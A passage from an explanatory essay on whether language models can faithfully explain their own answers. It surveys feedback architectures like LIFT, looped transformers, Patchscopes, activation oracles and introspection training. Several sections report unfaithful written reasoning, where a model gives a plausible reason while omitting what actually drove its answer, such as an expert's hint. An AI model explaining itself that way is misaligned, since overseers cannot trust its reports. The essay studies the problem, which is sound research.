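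The two possibilities overlap if the model has already stored a conclusion while reading the question, as in Li's prompts. The model could then read the same stored preference for Saturn both when it answers and when it explains, and that preference would have helped produce the answer. But when it explains, the model could also rebuild the preference from the other cells of the question, and patching the whole question at various positions does not distinguish between reading the stored preference and rebuilding it.

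Working through the question again with the same computation often gives the right reason for an answer. It fails when the answer came about in a different way. Suppose the model favoured B but random sampling picked "A". A model that works through the question again might find the expert's opinion convincing and explain why it chose B, or it might invent a reason for A. The states at position 81 would still show that B had been ahead.

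A researcher could separate the two sources by making the cache inconsistent. The columns up to 83 would keep the states from the original question, in which the expert favours (B). For the columns of the follow-up question and the explanation only, the researcher would replace every cell before column 81, including those of the expert's sentence, with cells from a run in which the expert favours (C). These later columns would then read a question in which the expert favours (C), while columns 81 to 83 still held the decision made with the expert who favoured (B). If the model wrote that its answer would have been different without an expert who favoured (B), that information could have come only from columns 81 to 83. If it mentioned an expert who favoured (C), it would have relied on the question instead.

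## What would give an explanation better access?

To report what column 81 computed, a model needs enough layers to use late results, and it needs attention heads and later layers that turn those results into words. Researchers have tried to provide the layers by changing the architecture, having the model write out its steps, and copying hidden states from outside. Others have trained models to describe what the states contain.

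### Feeding the top of one column into the next

The most direct way to save a late result is to send it to the bottom of the next column. The Feedback Transformer (Fan and colleagues, 2021) was an early design that did this. Tirosh and colleagues point out that it computes the returned states exactly, so the columns must be computed one after another, even in training.

Their own design, LIFT (Latent Information Feedback Transformer), avoids the wait. At the top of each column, the model picks a token as usual, but it also passes a shortened list of probabilities to the next column as a state:

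- state: s(i+1) = softmax(top_k(o(i)) / τ)

Here o(i) stands for the scores of all tokens at the top of column i, top_k keeps only the k highest, and τ is a fixed temperature. The language models use k = 1,024 and τ = 1.5. The model averages the looked-up vectors of the remaining tokens, weighted by the state, and a small extra block combines this average with the vector of the sampled token. The result goes into layer 1.

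In the planet conversation, column 82 would then start with the odds from column 81 as well as the letter "B". If column 81 gave B 60 per cent and A 40 per cent, the state would hold about 57 and 43 per cent, because a temperature of 1.5 flattens the difference. Column 95 could read these odds in layer 1, with 31 full layers left. In an ordinary transformer, these final odds never reach the cache. A forced answer would also be easier to spot, because if an experimenter wrote "(B)" after column 81 had strongly favoured A, column 82 would receive both the letter and the odds against it.

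The state would help less in explaining why the model gave its answer. It lists the words that could have come next, with their probabilities, and B would get the same 57 per cent whether the cause was the expert's sentence or a wrong figure for Saturn's speed. Tirosh and colleagues cite evidence that such probabilities retain much of the information in the text that produced them. The smaller probabilities may therefore hold traces of the expert's sentence, but a later column would have to decode them.

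To train LIFT in parallel, the researchers use a second language model as a teacher. The teacher reads the training text first and produces a state for every position. The new model receives each token with the teacher's state, and learns to predict both the next token and the teacher's next state. In the last tenth of training it trains on its own states, and afterwards it runs without the teacher.

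Tirosh and colleagues first tested LIFT on a task where theory predicts that depth matters. The model sees a starting order of five objects and a sequence of instructions for rearranging them, and has to give the final order. An ordinary two-layer transformer solved sequences of up to 6 instructions after 40,000 training steps, and scored 3 per cent on sequences of 12. With this model as its teacher, a two-layer LIFT model solved all the sequences of 12 after 5,000 training steps, and half of the sequences of 16.

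A student can probably beat its teacher in this way because the teacher's states are correct for the first 6 steps. The student can start from the correct order at step 6 and add another 6 steps with its own two layers. The student still failed on sequences longer than those it was trained on. When the teacher was a sequentially trained LIFT model, however, a student trained only on sequences of up to 16 steps got 96 per cent right at 32 steps and 65 per cent at 64.

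The gains on ordinary text were smaller. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

| Parameters | LIFT | LIFT, feedback off | Transformer, same amount of text | Transformer, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 30.65 | 32.44 | 32.43 | 31.04 |
| 350 million | 23.82 | 24.96 | 25.15 | 24.32 |
| 1 billion | 18.81 | 19.62 | 19.79 | 19.17 |

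With the feedback off, LIFT does about as well as an ordinary transformer, so most of the gain comes from the feedback. The benefit of feedback is less clear for arithmetic, where one would expect extra depth to help most. At 1 billion parameters, a model that learned from a teacher but had no feedback did slightly better than LIFT (1.95 against 1.99 bits per byte, where lower is better). The results for the two larger sizes also come from a single training run each.

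LIFT adds 3 per cent to the parameters of the largest model, and running the teacher adds computation to training. LIFT also makes rereading harder because each column needs a state from the one before it. It can process a given text in one parallel pass only by replacing those states with a learned placeholder. If a service discarded the cache after the planet answer and rebuilt it this way, column 82 would still contain the letter but not the odds, whereas rebuilding an ordinary transformer's cache would produce the same cache. Repeating the parallel pass a few times recovers much of the benefit.

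Other recent designs feed back hidden states instead of probabilities, and hidden states could in principle carry a reason as well as a result. These designs approximate the sequential computation by running the whole text through the model several times. Tirosh and colleagues tested two of the designs, and both predicted text worse than an ordinary transformer that used the same amount of computation.

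Tirosh and colleagues did not ask their models to explain an answer, and nobody else seems to have tested this kind of feedback on self-explanation. The closest experiments use looped transformers.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends each hidden state through the same layers several times before it picks a token. Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and runs them four times, which gives each column a depth of 192. Looping gives a later column more layers to use what it reads, but it doesn't send late results back to the bottom. In the usual design, what column 81 computes in its fourth pass can be read by column 95 only in column 95's own fourth pass. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) makes the similar point that depth still limits a looped model's ability to keep track of a changing situation.

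In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) tested whether looping helps a model report what its hidden states contain. They asked Ouro models to judge whether answers were safe or mathematically correct, and compared the verdicts with those of a linear classifier trained on the hidden states. With more loops, the models' verdicts improved. The gap to the classifier also narrowed, but partly because the classifier got worse. The maths answers came from a different model, Qwen3-235B, so this part of the test didn't measure whether a model can look back at its own computation.

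Chen and colleagues also repeated Lindsey's injection experiment with 50 concepts. The models got better at naming a concept only when the researchers injected it in the last loop.

Wang and Reid (2026) report a possible reason in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. At the end of every loop, Ouro turns its state into a form close to words, and the next loop rebuilds its concepts from that form. A change in an early loop therefore tends to disappear unless the researchers repeat it in every later loop.

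Wang and Reid also tested Huginn, a model that runs a core of 4 layers 16 times. Huginn put concepts it had computed itself into words in 98 per cent of cases, but in 97 attempts it never named a concept the researchers had injected. Only Ouro could name injected concepts, which Wang and Reid link to training. Ouro's developers trained every loop to end in a readable prediction, while Huginn's trained only the last one to do so. A model that can't name an injected concept may therefore still be able to put concepts it computed itself into words.

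### Writing the steps down first

A model can also make a result from its late layers available to its early layers by writing it down. Before answering the planet question, it might write, "The expert suggests Saturn, so I'll go with (B)." Column 95 can then read these words starting at layer 1. This works with any existing model, and a long chain of reasoning can pass on many such results.

But text can do this job without describing the computation, as Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens*. They see written reasoning as a state, a record of what the model needs to continue. They compare the model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. This person would write down whatever helped them continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and would leave out most of the thinking in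 between.

Their main example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program writes down each number and uses all the earlier ones to find the next:

- C_n = C_0·C_(n−1) + C_1·C_(n−2) + … + C_(n−1)·C_0

To get 42, the program adds 1×14, 1×5, 2×2, 5×1 and 14×1. It needs the written numbers for this, but they don't show which formula it used. Another formula for the same sequence uses only the previous number, and at this step it multiplies 14 by 3. A program using that formula would write the same numbers.

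A program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still compute correctly, but a human reader would misunderstand every entry.

There is evidence of both problems in language models. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which written reasoning left out factors that had affected the answer, and others in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered accurately. In the planet conversation, the model could write "Saturn turns once in under eleven hours, so (B)" after the expert's opinion had already determined its answer. Column 95 could read that sentence from layer 1, which would make the incomplete explanation easier to give than the true one.

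Levy and colleagues call the tokens the only thing that persists between steps, but rebuilding the cache from them also restores the model's intermediate results. The whiteboard comparison omits this. To include it, rereading each word on the board would also have to bring back much of what the person was thinking when they wrote it. An explanation can therefore draw on the states behind the reasoning as well as on its words, within the usual limits of depth.

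Written reasoning takes time and memory because the model runs all its layers for every token. It helps a later explanation only if the chat software keeps it in the conversation.

### Copying a late state into an early layer

Researchers can copy a late hidden state to a lower layer, as in back-patching, without waiting for the model to write the result down. Patchscopes, the method that Biran and colleagues used to look for John Lennon, does this with a separate prompt that ends in "x". In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) applied Patchscopes to the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". They recorded the hidden state of "Wales" at every layer of a 40-layer model, put each state in place of "x" at the first layer of the separate prompt, and let the model generate a description. Across the examples in the study, the model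 usually identified who or what a name referred to before layer 20.

The layer rule still holds within each run, but the copied state enters the new run at an early layer. If a researcher copied column 81's h^24 into the first layer of a 32-layer model running such a prompt, the model would have about 31 layers to interpret it, compared with seven for column 95.

More layers don't make every state readable. Hussein and colleagues also used Patchscopes to have the model name attributes, such as a country's largest city, from the hidden state of the country's name. Patchscopes did better than trained classifiers on 7 of 8 tasks with states from the lower layers, but the classifiers did better on 4 of them with states from some upper layers. The researchers suggest that in those layers the model has shifted from interpreting its input to predicting the next token.

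A correct description can also contain more than the state did. If the model answers "Madrid" when given a state for Spain, it may have looked up the city in the second run. Similarly, a model given a state from column 81 could add a plausible reason of its own.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models fine-tuned to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Their training combines questions about system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), classification tasks, and prediction of the text around a state. The oracles could also handle kinds of questions that differed substantially from those in their training.

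According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard recipe adds the states after the oracle's second layer, so an oracle with 32 layers has 30 left to interpret them. The paper also describes a problem with testing oracles, which may reconstruct the original text from a hidden state and answer from that. If a researcher asked why the model chose B, an oracle might recover the sentence about the expert from column 81's state and guess that the expert had mattered, as anyone with the transcript could.

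These tools may not yet add much to the transcript. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which tools that read hidden states, including activation oracles, gave no advantage over the transcript alone for predicting how a model's behaviour would change under different conditions. They also require access to the model's internals and someone to choose which layers and tokens to examine, so a user who types "why?" into a chat can't use them.

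### Training a model to describe its own states

Another approach is to give the model itself practice in describing its internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of questions, using the results of experiments and other interpretability methods as the correct answers. (The first author is not the Li of the order-status experiment.) The questions were:

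- what kind of text activates a given feature
- how the output changes when a researcher replaces a hidden state
- how the answer changes when a hint such as "Hint: B" is missing from the prompt

For the first two, the researchers put the vector in at the explaining model's input, so even a state from a late layer passes through all of that model's layers, as in Patchscopes. For the third, the model receives only text. The table shows how often the answers about Qwen3-8B were exactly right.

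| Model giving the explanation | Replaced state | Missing hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that its answer would be different without the hint in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the hint changed its answer in about half of all cases. The task is similar to the planet question, and Guo and colleagues used the same kind of task when they found introspective coupling.

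Li and colleagues train a copy of the model to describe the original, which they leave unchanged. They note that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. The copy also answers questions about states and prompts that the researchers give it, not about an answer it gave earlier in the conversation.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) comes closer to the situation of a user who asks a model why it gave an answer. The researchers fine-tuned a model to report simple signals from its own hidden states at earlier tokens of the same text. To do this, the model had to change what it computes at the position where it gives the report. This fits Zou and colleagues' finding that a report depends on how well the reading heads are tuned to a state. The components that detect anomalies also helped report these signals, so a model may use some of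 the same components to report natural states and injected ones.

Training of this kind takes a lot of work, mainly because researchers must first produce the correct answers, which they can do only for questions that an experiment or another method can settle. Li and colleagues used tens of thousands of examples, but when trained on just 0.8 per cent of the available features, Llama-3.1-8B already reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores for describing features and hidden states. Another concern, raised by Singh and colleagues, is that fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one task without revealing any general ability to introspect.

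### Is a model its own best interpreter?

Li and colleagues found that models trained to explain themselves usually did better than other models trained on the same data. They take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model can use information about its internals that other models lack.

Their results for features suggest that the advantage depends less on a model describing itself. Another language model rated how well each description of a Llama-3.1-8B feature matched the reference description. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and 63.9 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, scored 77.0. It was describing another model's features, so access to itself can't explain its score.

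The advantage seems to depend on how similar the two models' hidden states are. Li and colleagues found this correlation, and when they began by training a conversion between the models' states, Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 63.9 to 74.1.

That explanation doesn't work for the missing hint, because no hidden states pass between the models in that task. Qwen3-8B still beat Llama-3.1-8B by 25 percentage points. It may have worked through the question with and without the hint, using nearly the same weights as the model it was describing. Singh and colleagues make this argument about an earlier study. They hold that a model that simulates its own computation has privileged access, but that this isn't enough for introspection, because the model can do it without representing its own states.

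*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how each model's behaviour would change in realistic conversations. A model trained on claims about the other did as well as one trained on claims about itself. The task may explain the different result, since a model can work out a single answer letter in one pass but not its behaviour over a whole reply.

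Some evidence also favours self-explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted another model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from those of an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Part of this advantage may come from access to written reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't reason in writing first. The advantage could also come from stored states, or from general tendencies that shape both a model's answers and its explanations.

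*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites Song and colleagues' finding that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than they predict that of other models. This is weak evidence against access to stored states, because the cache doesn't record the temperature. Researchers would have to alter the stored states to find out whether an explanation depends on them, since comparisons between models can't show this.
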